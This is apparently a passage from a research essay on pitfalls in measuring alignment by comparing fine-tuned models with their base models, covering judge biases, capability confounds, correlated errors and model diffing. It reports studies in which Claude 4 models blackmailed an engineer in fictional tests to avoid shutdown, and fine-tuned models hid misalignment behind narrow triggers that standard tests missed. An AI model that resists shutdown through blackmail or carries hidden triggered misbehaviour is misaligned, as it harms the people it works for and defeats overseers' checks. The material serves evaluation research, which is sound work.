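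*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows the same effect in a real model. The researchers added a signal linked to misalignment to the model's internal activations and gradually increased its strength. The share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned rose at first, then fell. It fell because most answers had become incoherent, although the drop looked like recovery. Most of the remaining coherent answers were misaligned, and at the highest strength all of them were.

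Lost ability can make a fine-tuned model look safer when it is tested on harmful requests and less honest when it is tested on factual questions. For example, Sun and colleagues' Llama model gave fewer correct answers on SimpleQA, which they class as a test of truthfulness. The model may have become less truthful or just less able to recall facts.

### Adjusting for ability

The simplest remedy is to report ability alongside alignment. Domingues and colleagues do this in EMERGE, which reports each model's capability, coherence and refusals as well as its misalignment. This doesn't remove the bias from the misalignment rate, so readers still have to work out how much of the rate is due to lost ability. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), most of the narrowly fine-tuned models kept their GSM8K scores, but the two that contradicted themselves most lost 20 and 16 points. The paper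 acknowledges that this loss could confound the results, but the scores can't show by how much.

The ability test also has to match the task. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on ARC rose from 78.2% to 86.9% during the training that taught it to answer in single letters. A reader who saw only that score would think the model had become more capable. When requests call for written answers, an evaluator needs to check written answers, preferably to harmless requests of similar difficulty.

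Another remedy is to score only coherent answers, a common practice in research on emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a judge rates each answer's coherence and alignment from 0 to 100. The researchers normally discard answers with a coherence of 50 or less and count the rest as misaligned if their alignment is below 30. Discarding incoherent answers affects the misalignment rate even when most answers are coherent. In one experiment from *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), 918 of 1,200 answers were coherent and 54 of those were misaligned, which is 5.9% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers.

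This filter introduces selection bias, because the coherent answers may come from easier or less harmful requests. It can also discard far more answers from one model than from the other. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on harmless computer code reduced the average coherence of Qwen3, an assistant, from 98.8 to 45.6, whereas GPT-4o's barely changed. An evaluator can restrict the comparison to requests that both models answer coherently, but the result then applies only to those requests. If a model answers incoherently 40% of the time, it also gives users fewer harmful answers than the filtered rate suggests.

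Excluding refusals can cause a similar problem. For behaviors such as deception and hallucination, Domingues and colleagues leave refusals out of the denominator because a refusal contains no claim to check. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 30 of them falsely, then learns to decline 40 that it used to answer correctly. It still gives 30 false answers, but its measured rate of false answers rises from 30% to 50%. Publishing the refusal rate as well makes this effect visible.

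The third remedy is to compare models of equal ability. An evaluator could choose two checkpoints with the same score on a general test, or use only harmful requests that need a skill both models have shown on a harmless task. Matched checkpoints may still differ in other ways. For example, an earlier checkpoint of the fine-tuned model might match the base model's ability only because it has had less alignment training, so the comparison would understate the effect of the full training. Matching by task avoids this problem, but it leaves out the requests that only one of the models can handle, and these may be the most dangerous.

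For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues also train a control model on the same prompts with good answers, so that any damage from fine-tuning in general should appear in both models. But the two models don't always end up equally able. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Qwen3.5 had an average coherence of 76.7 after training on secure code and 42.5 after training on insecure code. A difference in their misalignment could still come partly from the difference in coherence.

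Adjusting for ability can also hide an effect that developers intended. If they deliberately make a model worse at designing weapons, the lost ability is the safety improvement, and an evaluator who compares only models equally skilled at weapons design would miss it. The unadjusted rate is the better guide to how much harm the model could do, and the adjusted rate is the better guide to whether it has become less willing to do harm.

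## Does a weak comparator mislead the judge?

A base model that rambles or answers incoherently is an easy opponent. If a judge reads its answers beside the fine-tuned model's and picks the better one each time, the fine-tuned model may win almost every comparison. Two different problems with this design go by the name "anchoring". One is statistical: a comparator that nearly always loses can't tell good models apart, however accurate the judge is. The other is psychological: an answer may seem better than it is because the one beside it is bad, which psychologists call a contrast effect. (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses the word for something else again, the influence of an earlier score that the judge can see.)

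### A comparator that nearly always loses

Suppose two models fine-tuned from the same base model are each compared with it on 500 prompts. Model A wins 97% of its comparisons and model B wins 98%, so A loses 15 and B loses 10. Only prompts on which A and B got different results help to rank them, and there are at most 25 of these. Even if there are 25, two equally good models would split them at least as unevenly as 15 to 10 about 42% of the time. The other prompts, at least 475 of them, show only that both models can beat the base model.

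A and B may still differ noticeably. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings, the chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) ÷ (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

where s is a model's rating. A's odds against the base model are 97 to 3, or about 32, and B's are 98 to 2, or 49. B's odds against A are therefore 49 ÷ 32, or about 1.5, so B should win about 60% of direct comparisons. This estimate is fragile, because a handful of mistaken verdicts would change it a lot, but it shows how much one point can hide when win rates are close to 100%.

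Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, calculate that an evaluator needs 153 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split between two models. If the two are compared directly and there are no ties, every prompt is informative, so 153 prompts are enough. With the base model as comparator, only about 5% of prompts are informative, so the evaluator would need about 3,100.

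Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested how the choice of comparator affects rankings in practice. They had five LLM judges compare every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, they built a reference ranking from all the pairs, then 22 more rankings, each using only the comparisons with one of the models. They compared each of these rankings with the reference using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

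Models from the middle of the ranking made the best comparators, and those at either end made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the correlation was 0.957 for Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, but 0.818 for o3, the strongest, and 0.827 for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest. The reason is the same as in the example. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. On average, a prompt distinguished two models 45% of the time with o3 as comparator and 61% of the time with the best comparator. To detect a 55–45 split, an evaluator would need about 1,000 prompts with the best comparator and 1,370 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard has.

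The evidence that a comparator misleads the judge is more consistent for strong comparators than for weak ones. With all five judges, o3 produced the worst match, whereas Llama 4 Maverick did fairly well with two of them, at 0.905 and 0.922. But in a smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the old Falcon 40B Instruct produced a correlation of 0.600, against 0.964 for the best comparators. Every comparator in these tests had been post-trained, so applying the result to base models is an inference, though a reasonable one, since a base model would probably lose even more predictably than Falcon.

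A fine-tuned model can still be compared with its base. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparison wherever there is a natural baseline, such as the existing method that a new training method modifies, as long as nobody draws conclusions about other pairs of models. A fine-tuned model's base is a natural baseline if the question is what training changed. But it is a mistake to decide which of two fine-tuned models is better by comparing their win rates against the base.

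Even an ordinary comparator can't reveal small differences between models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, compared 12 models with GPT-4o-mini and estimated that, with 500 prompts and one judge, two win rates must differ by about 10 points to be distinguishable. Of 53 published win-rate improvements that Anand found, 37 were too small to detect at the benchmarks' usual sizes.

### Does an answer look better beside a bad one?

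A pure contrast effect would rarely change the winner. A decent answer may look excellent beside a terrible one, but it would have won anyway, and a win rate doesn't record the margin. Contrast matters more when the judge also scores the answers, or when a reader takes a high win rate as evidence that the answers were good.

What human raters have just read affects their scores, though not always in the same direction. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, analysed three datasets and found that a poor item could push the next item's score up or down. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers rated five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two worst items got lower scores the later they appeared, and the best item got somewhat higher ones. Raters probably begin cautiously because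 something more extreme may follow, then spread their scores out as they learn the range. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator, after several highly subjective texts in a row, noticed a tendency to rate the next texts as less subjective than usual.

None of these human experiments used outputs from a base model, so the size of any contrast effect in base-model comparisons is unknown. An experiment to measure it wouldn't be hard to design. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* keeps the source text fixed and degrades the translation of some sentences to see how this affects individual sentences' scores. In an equivalent test, people would score the same assistant's answer beside its base model's answer, beside another assistant's, and alone.

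Evidence on LLM judges is also indirect. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), two Llama 3 models ranked three answers. Replacing one of the answers reversed the judge's preference between the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. Much of this apparent effect of context could be noise, because judges also change their verdicts when the answers stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, with the order of the answers randomised. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the judge's most common verdict for that pair. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

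Showing a judge a bad answer may even help. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four answers separately and checked whether the correct one got the highest score. Accuracy was 71.7% with no example in the prompt, 72.4% with a good scored answer to another question, and 73.8% with a bad one. These differences are small and disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per answer. The judge also saw the bad example before each of the four answers, so it couldn't favor one of them, whereas a poor base-model answer might favor the assistant's.

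### Side by side or separately?

A better-documented weakness of side-by-side judgement is that irrelevant differences can decide the result. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with several early chatbots, and recorded which answer each of four Llama and Qwen judges preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when they saw both answers together, but their preference changed only about 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

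Part of that gap may arise because judges notice fewer differences when they score answers separately, and so notice fewer irrelevant ones. But a second experiment made it easier to tell which differences were irrelevant. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions, such as a number of paragraphs, that a program could check. When both answers obeyed all three, separate scores were identical in 85–93% of cases, while side-by-side judges declared a tie in only 2–7%. When one answer broke one or two instructions but sounded assertive, side-by-side judges often failed to penalise it, whereas separate scoring remained about as accurate as before.

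An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), found that whether a judge does better scoring answers separately or comparing them side by side depends on the answers. On 319 pairs in which the worse answer was written to look good, GPT-4 picked the right answer 83% of the time with separate scores and less than 78% of the time side by side. On ordinary MT-Bench answers, it agreed with human judges 55% of the time with separate scores and 68% side by side. Jeong and colleagues also read 100 of the explanations that a side-by-side judge gave for wrong verdicts. In 64, the judge correctly described the worse answer's flaws but still chose it.

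Later studies give more cases in which side-by-side judgement did better:

| Study | Separate scoring | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| *PersEvalBench* (2026), use of a user's history in 403 pairs | 63.0% correct, 35.9% tied | 89.0% correct |
| *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 3,662 pairs with tied scores | no preference | 78.5% correct |

In both, separate scoring failed mainly by giving two unequal answers the same score. However, *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the methods.

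Different judges also agree more when they compare answers side by side. Anand measured this with a reliability coefficient:

reliability = V_s ÷ (V_s + V_sj)

where V_s is the variance in results due to differences between the models under test, and V_sj is the variance due to particular judges favoring particular models. This is the highest reliability that one judge can reach, even with unlimited prompts. It was 0.986 side by side and between 0.80 and 0.93 for separate scores from current judges. But agreement isn't accuracy. If every judge likes a confident tone, they will agree about which model is better, and the coefficient will be high even when they are all wrong. Anand's results are therefore compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues.

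Separate scoring seems the better choice for comparisons with a base model. Side-by-side judgement is most useful for close pairs, where separate scores tie. Yagubyan deliberately used close pairs, and their average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10 even though the judges kept picking winners. A base model's raw answer and an assistant's are seldom that close, so scoring them separately loses little and reduces the influence of style.

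### The advantage of sounding like an assistant

Post-training also teaches a model to write clearly and confidently, so a judge who likes such writing will prefer the fine-tuned model even if training made it no more honest and no less willing to cause harm.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, only the fine-tuned model gives a misaligned answer on 100, only the base model does on another 100, and the two behave equally well or badly on the remaining 800. Suppose also that the judge always prefers the aligned answer when only one is misaligned, and otherwise prefers the fine-tuned model's answer 90% of the time because of its style. The fine-tuned model then wins 100 + 720 = 820 comparisons, a win rate of 82%, even though the two models have the same misalignment rate.

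Tripathi and colleagues provide some evidence of this, because one of the models in MT-Bench is LLaMA-13B, a base model. They had another model make the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, including LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-13B, an assistant made from it. When the judge compared answers side by side, both models rose sharply in the ranking. The rewriting model was told to change only the tone, but it may also have made rambling answers more coherent. The study didn't report separate results for comparisons between LLaMA-13B and the assistants made from it, which would have been the most direct test.

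Other features of assistants' answers can have the same effect. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges compared two answers with the same content, one of which included something like a citation. GPT-5.5 chose that answer 85.8% of the time on one set of questions, but two other commercial judges chose it about half the time. Extra length didn't explain the preference.

Style matters to someone choosing a writing assistant, because an honest answer that nobody can follow isn't much use. In that case, the win rate is a fair measure of which model people would rather have. It is misleading as evidence about values, because a model that manipulates people in polished prose could easily beat an honest one that rambles.

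### How well do the remedies work?

When a judge scores each answer separately, it doesn't see the other answer, but style can still affect the score. Judges still changed their preference 9% of the time in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, and a judge that mistakes rambling for misbehavior would still favor the assistant. Scores also tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge gave the better answer a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs, and an equal or higher one in 92.6%. For an alignment test, it helps to ask the judge a narrow question, such as whether the answer gives usable help with a burglary, instead of asking for a general quality score.

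Judges also need to score each answer without seeing the other. When Cohere evaluated its model *Command A* (2025), annotators saw two answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 before stating a preference. This makes them think about each answer, but a contrast effect could still influence the scores. Jeong and colleagues tried a similar compromise, in which LLM judges analysed each answer on its own before comparing the two. GPT-4's accuracy on the deceptive pairs rose to 81%, but its agreement with people on ordinary answers fell from 68% to 65%.

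Hiding the models' names is easy and worth doing. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), annotators saw answers labelled only A and B, with the labels randomised for every question, and were told to judge content rather than presentation. But a judge can still tell which model wrote an answer that goes on to invent three more questions from the user. LLM judges may also favour a model without being told its name. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models and found that judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The preference was closely related to how probable the judge found the text. If that relationship is causal, a judge that is itself an assistant could favour the fine-tuned model simply because its answers read more like the judge's own.

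Randomising the order of the answers prevents one model from always having the better position. In Anand's experiment, a model's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first. Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs. Running each comparison in both orders is better because it also shows which verdicts depend on position.

Telling a judge to ignore style has produced mixed results. Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to consider only the formatting instructions and disregard length, but the judges still favored assertive answers. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, GPT-5.5 chose a worse answer with citations in 50.5% of cases, and prompts that warned against this bias reduced the figure to zero. These prompts may have worked because they named the exact feature to ignore. An evaluator can't do that without knowing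 which feature is influencing the judge. The paper's subtitle also warns of "resolution loss", a reduced ability to detect real differences in quality.

A more thorough control is to make the answers similar in style. The evaluator could have a third model rewrite both answers in the same plain prose, then check a sample by hand to make sure the rewriting hasn't removed a threat or added a refusal. Alternatively, the evaluator could prompt the base model with worked examples on harmless subjects, so that it answers like an assistant. Prompting it this way also makes its losses less predictable, which reduces the statistical problem.

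Adding comparators helps when ranking several fine-tuned models, but choosing a good one matters more. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that rankings based on a single randomly chosen comparator had an average correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking, and the correlation rose as they added more comparators. Using only the strongest model as the comparator gave 0.82. They advise checking a candidate comparator on a few prompts first, and found that ten were enough to identify the least informative ones. With only three models, such as a base model and two fine-tuned versions, the evaluator can compare every pair, which takes three judgements per prompt. The two comparisons with the base show what each training run changed, and the third shows which fine-tuned model the judge prefers.

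## Which failures does the comparison miss because both models share them?

Items that both models fail add nothing to the gain over base. In the earlier example of 500 items, where the base model failed 20% and the fine-tuned model 12%, the 50 shared failures were five-sixths of the fine-tuned model's total. If the models shared 200 failures instead of 50 and still differed on the same 60 items, the base model would fail 50% of the test and the fine-tuned model 42%, and the gain would still be 8 points.

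An overlap of 50 items is far more than chance would produce, since two models with unrelated failures would share only about 12. The two published rates don't reveal the overlap, which could be anything from 0 to 60 items. A reader who also has the paired standard error can work it out:

shared failures ÷ n = ½ × (r_base + r_tuned − gain² − n × SE²)

With rates of 0.20 and 0.12, a gain of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.015, this comes to 0.10, or 50 items.

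Counting failures finds only those that a test records. Other shared failures look like passes, either because no test item provokes them or because the judge overlooks them.

| Shared failure | What the test records | Would a fixed limit on the same test count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from pretraining and visible on the test | Both models fail | Yes |
| Never provoked by the test | Both models pass | No |
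| Provoked, but overlooked by the judge | Both models pass | No |

These categories can overlap, since a failure that the test never provokes may also come from pretraining.

### Letting assessors say that both models failed

A win rate can hide shared failures as thoroughly as subtraction does. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* reports on models trained to answer questions in line with an Islamic ethical framework. Three senior scholars compared pairs of answers to 150 new questions. They could prefer either answer, declare a tie if both were good, or choose "Both Fail". One scholar preferred the model trained on all the new data in 35.3% of comparisons and its comparator in 6.7%, but chose "Both Fail" in 31.3%. If those failures had been recorded as ties, and all ties split evenly, the new model would have had a win rate of 64%, and the results would not have shown that it failed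 on at least 47 of the 150 questions.

The comparator was a post-trained model, not a base model. The researchers took a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with extra pretraining in Arabic and English and ran full post-training on about three million examples. They trained the new model the same way but added the new data, so the comparison measures what that data contributed. A raw base model would probably have failed more of the questions, and so would have shared more of the new model's failures.

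The number of shared failures depended on who was judging. The other two scholars chose "Both Fail" in 14.2% and 10.7% of the same comparisons, and agreement on individual questions was low (0.151 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The first scholar's verdicts were consistent in that about 81% of the questions on which that scholar failed both models also got "Both Fail" when the comparator was compared with a version trained on only the supervised part of the new data. For the other two, the figures were 4.8% and 12.5%. The supervised-only version had often handled those questions adequately, so the later preference training may have introduced new failures on questions where the comparator also failed. A both-fail verdict therefore doesn't prove that the failure was inherited, because two models can fail the same item for different reasons.

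### Failures inherited from pretraining

To show that a failure is inherited, researchers need the raw base model and a way to check that both models fail in the same way. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this for a harmless tendency to give the same answer when many would do. They asked models to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They posed each question 30 times directly, then in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if one answer dominated the direct replies and largely persisted across the scenarios, and shallow if it dominated only the direct replies.

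The Olmo 3 7B base model had deep biases on 9.8% of the questions. The rate was 10.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 12.6% at the end of post-training. A comparison with the base would show a change of less than 3 points and miss the deep biases that were present throughout. Post-training had a much larger effect on shallow biases, which rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Similar rates could come from different questions, so Vo and colleagues also compared the answers. For the deepest biases, the supervised fine-tuned model's top answer matched the base model's in 62.3% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the shallowest.

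Vo and colleagues also conclude that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones. The better evidence is that changing the prompt cut deep biases by 1.6 points and shallow ones by 5.8, or about 15% and 23%. Further fine-tuning for variety cut them by 4.5 and 10.3 points, but this is weaker evidence because the supervised model started with more than twice as many shallow biases as deep ones. Relative to its overall rates, both cuts are about 40%.

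*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) similarly found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model had more similar patterns of cognitive bias than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why pretraining has such a lasting influence. They treat a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and then gets a little further training on something else. Its fit to both datasets gets worse, but by very different amounts. Up to a constant factor,

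loss of fit to alignment data ÷ loss of fit to pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data ÷ size of alignment data

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches further under the same pull. Their proof assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution, and they name this assumption as its main limitation.

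Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B, on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster, and then the decline slowed. The researchers interpreted the fast phase as a return towards pretraining behavior and the slow phase as a sign that the models had nearly reached it. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. In another experiment, they saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained them on one another's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers produced a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny.

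Further fine-tuning caused this reversion, so the theory suggests that some of the failures that appear repaired in a comparison could return if someone trains the model again. It doesn't predict that a deployed model will drift back towards its base on its own. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this theory, the riskiest training examples are those that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

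In a more serious failure, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they now think this happened largely because gaps in the safety training left the model to fall back on its "pretraining prior", meaning its expectations from pretraining about how an AI would behave in such a story. They also considered whether the alignment training had rewarded such behavior by accident or other training had generalized badly.

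Kutasov and colleagues give several reasons. Nearly all of the alignment data was ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model acted on its own with tools. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs before giving it generic chat training, and it misbehaved significantly less than a model that had only the chat training. With a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's intended character, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Reinforcement learning improved alignment even in models without this extra material, which counts against the first two explanations.

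The stories are good evidence that a base model's expectations about AI characters affect the assistant made from it. They don't prove that the original blackmail came from those expectations, because good examples might also weaken a habit that post-training had created. Giving the base model the same scenarios would be a more direct test, although its answers would depend heavily on the prompt.

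### Failures that the test never provokes

A chat test would probably have missed the blackmail, whichever models it compared. A repair can also be narrow. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training taught the reasons for good behavior more broadly.

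*Conditional misalignment* reports experiments in which an ordinary test showed a complete recovery but a slightly different one didn't. The experiments started from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both already aligned chat models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which caused emergent misalignment, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Afterwards, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions and scored about the same as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

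The researchers then repeated the eight questions with a system prompt that asked for each answer inside a Python template, a format that resembles the insecure-code training. The misalignment rate was 0.41%, against zero for the original GPT-4o. At that rate, an evaluator who sampled only 100 answers would see no misaligned ones about two times in three. The rate with the template was much higher when the insecure code and the good conversations were mixed in a single dataset. A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25.0% with the template. With 20% insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22.3%.

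In these experiments, only the fine-tuned model had the hidden failure, but both it and the starting model scored almost perfectly on the standard questions, so a comparison would have shown almost no change. The result would be the same if both models had a hidden failure. A fixed standard applied to the same questions would miss the problem too, since the model trained on 90% insecure code would pass a 1% limit. The evaluator needs different questions with either method.

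Choosing those questions is difficult without knowing the training data. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Few people who hadn't read the recipes would think of testing questions about fish.

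Even knowing the training data may not be enough. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using a system prompt with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They intended this to keep the persona from appearing in normal use, and without a system prompt the models almost never called themselves Hitler. But a prompt with the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, could also bring the persona back.

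A wider range of tests helps somewhat. The paper describes earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training removed a model's misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Failures that the judge can't see

A test can provoke a failure and still record a pass if the judge has the same misconception as the model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

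Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. They often overrated related models the most. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favor models whose predictions are similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

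These studies mostly used questions with known answers, so applying them to alignment tests is an inference, but the effect on a comparison with the base could be serious. Suppose that, in the 500-item example, the judge overlooks 40 of the 50 failures that the two models share. The base model's measured failures drop from 100 to 60 (12%) and the fine-tuned model's from 60 to 20 (4%). The gain is still 8 points, so it doesn't reveal the missed failures, and the relative reduction rises from 40% to 67%. A developer with a fixed limit of 5% would approve the fine-tuned model, which actually fails 12% of the items.

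Adding more LLM judges helps less than one might expect. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

effective judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had also labelled. The nine judges provided about as much evidence as two independent ones, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole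 panel.

The cause of the shared errors is unclear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and another kind of automated judge. It lists common training, overly literal reading and unstated conventions among the possible reasons, but its data can't distinguish between them.

Human checks can catch these failures if people check the right items. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the judges' shared mistakes. The 40 overlooked failures are among the 430 items that both models appear to pass, so a random sample of 100 of those items would contain about nine of the failures. An evaluator short of time might recheck only the items where the two models got different verdicts, since only those affect the gain, but would then miss all 40.

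### Comparing the models' internal representations

Model diffing compares what happens inside two models rather than their answers, so it could in principle reveal a tendency that no test question provokes. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a small neural network that learns a single dictionary of concepts for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues applied it to the Gemma 2 2B base model and the chat model made from it in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025).

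Both models read the same text, and researchers record their activations, the lists of numbers that each model computes at a chosen layer. The crosscoder's encoder turns each pair of activations into one short list of active dictionary entries, called latents. Two decoders then try to reconstruct each model's activations from that list:

base activations ≈ Σ f_j × d_j(base) + constant

chat activations ≈ Σ f_j × d_j(chat) + constant

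Here f_j is the strength of latent j, which is the same for both models, and d_j is the direction that represents the latent in each model. The concept appears to be shared if d_j has a similar length in both models, and new in the chat model if d_j has zero length in the base model.

Minder and colleagues found that most of the apparently new concepts weren't new. The original crosscoder penalizes the length of every direction to keep the dictionary simple. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, this penalty can shrink its base-model direction to zero. The base model may also represent the same concept through a different combination of latents. To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much each supposedly new direction helped explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 latents that looked unique to the chat model failed this check.

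Researchers largely solved the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest latents. The remaining new concepts included several related to refusal and one that responded to false statements by the user. Without this correction, they would have credited post-training with concepts the model already had from pretraining.

Even an accurate list of new concepts leaves out the shared ones. Minder and colleagues write that they left the shared latents "relatively unexplored". In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) go further by designing the training to concentrate on change. They argue that an ordinary crosscoder uses most of its capacity on what the models have in common and misses the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Their version subtracts one model's activations from the other's and learns to predict the difference,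 with the shared latents set to zero for that step. This suits their purpose of finding behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into models, most of which were already assistants. But subtracting activations hides shared failures, just as subtracting test scores does. A tendency to deceive that was equally strong before and after training would contribute nothing to the difference.

The shared latents are still in the dictionary, so researchers can examine them. Finding a shared latent for deception wouldn't by itself reveal a failure, because a model also needs a concept of deception to recognize a scam. Researchers would have to test what the latent does, for example by strengthening it and observing whether the model starts to deceive. Kassem and colleagues run this kind of test on the latents they select. They strengthen and weaken each one in both the starting and fine-tuned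 models to find out whether the starting model could already produce the same behavior.

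## Is the model that improved most the best aligned?

If a developer tries three training methods on one base model, the method with the largest gain also produces the model with the lowest misalignment rate, because each gain is the same starting rate minus a final rate. Rankings by gain and by final rate can disagree only when the models have different starting rates. That happens when an evaluator compares assistants from several companies, or when one company changes its pretraining data. Then the most improved model can also have the highest misalignment rate, and *Alignment Pretraining* contains an example.

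### Eleven models with the same post-training

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves. They made a set of base models with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other web text. For the rest, they added synthetic news articles, research papers and film plots in which an AI behaves either well or badly in a difficult situation. They added these documents throughout training, only during midtraining, or in a short extra stage at the end. They then post-trained every model in the same way, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO.

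Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 two-choice scenarios from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 article-sourced scenarios but not those in the 1,503 textbook-sourced ones, so the textbook set tests whether the effects carry over to new situations. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, combining four wordings with both orders of the options.

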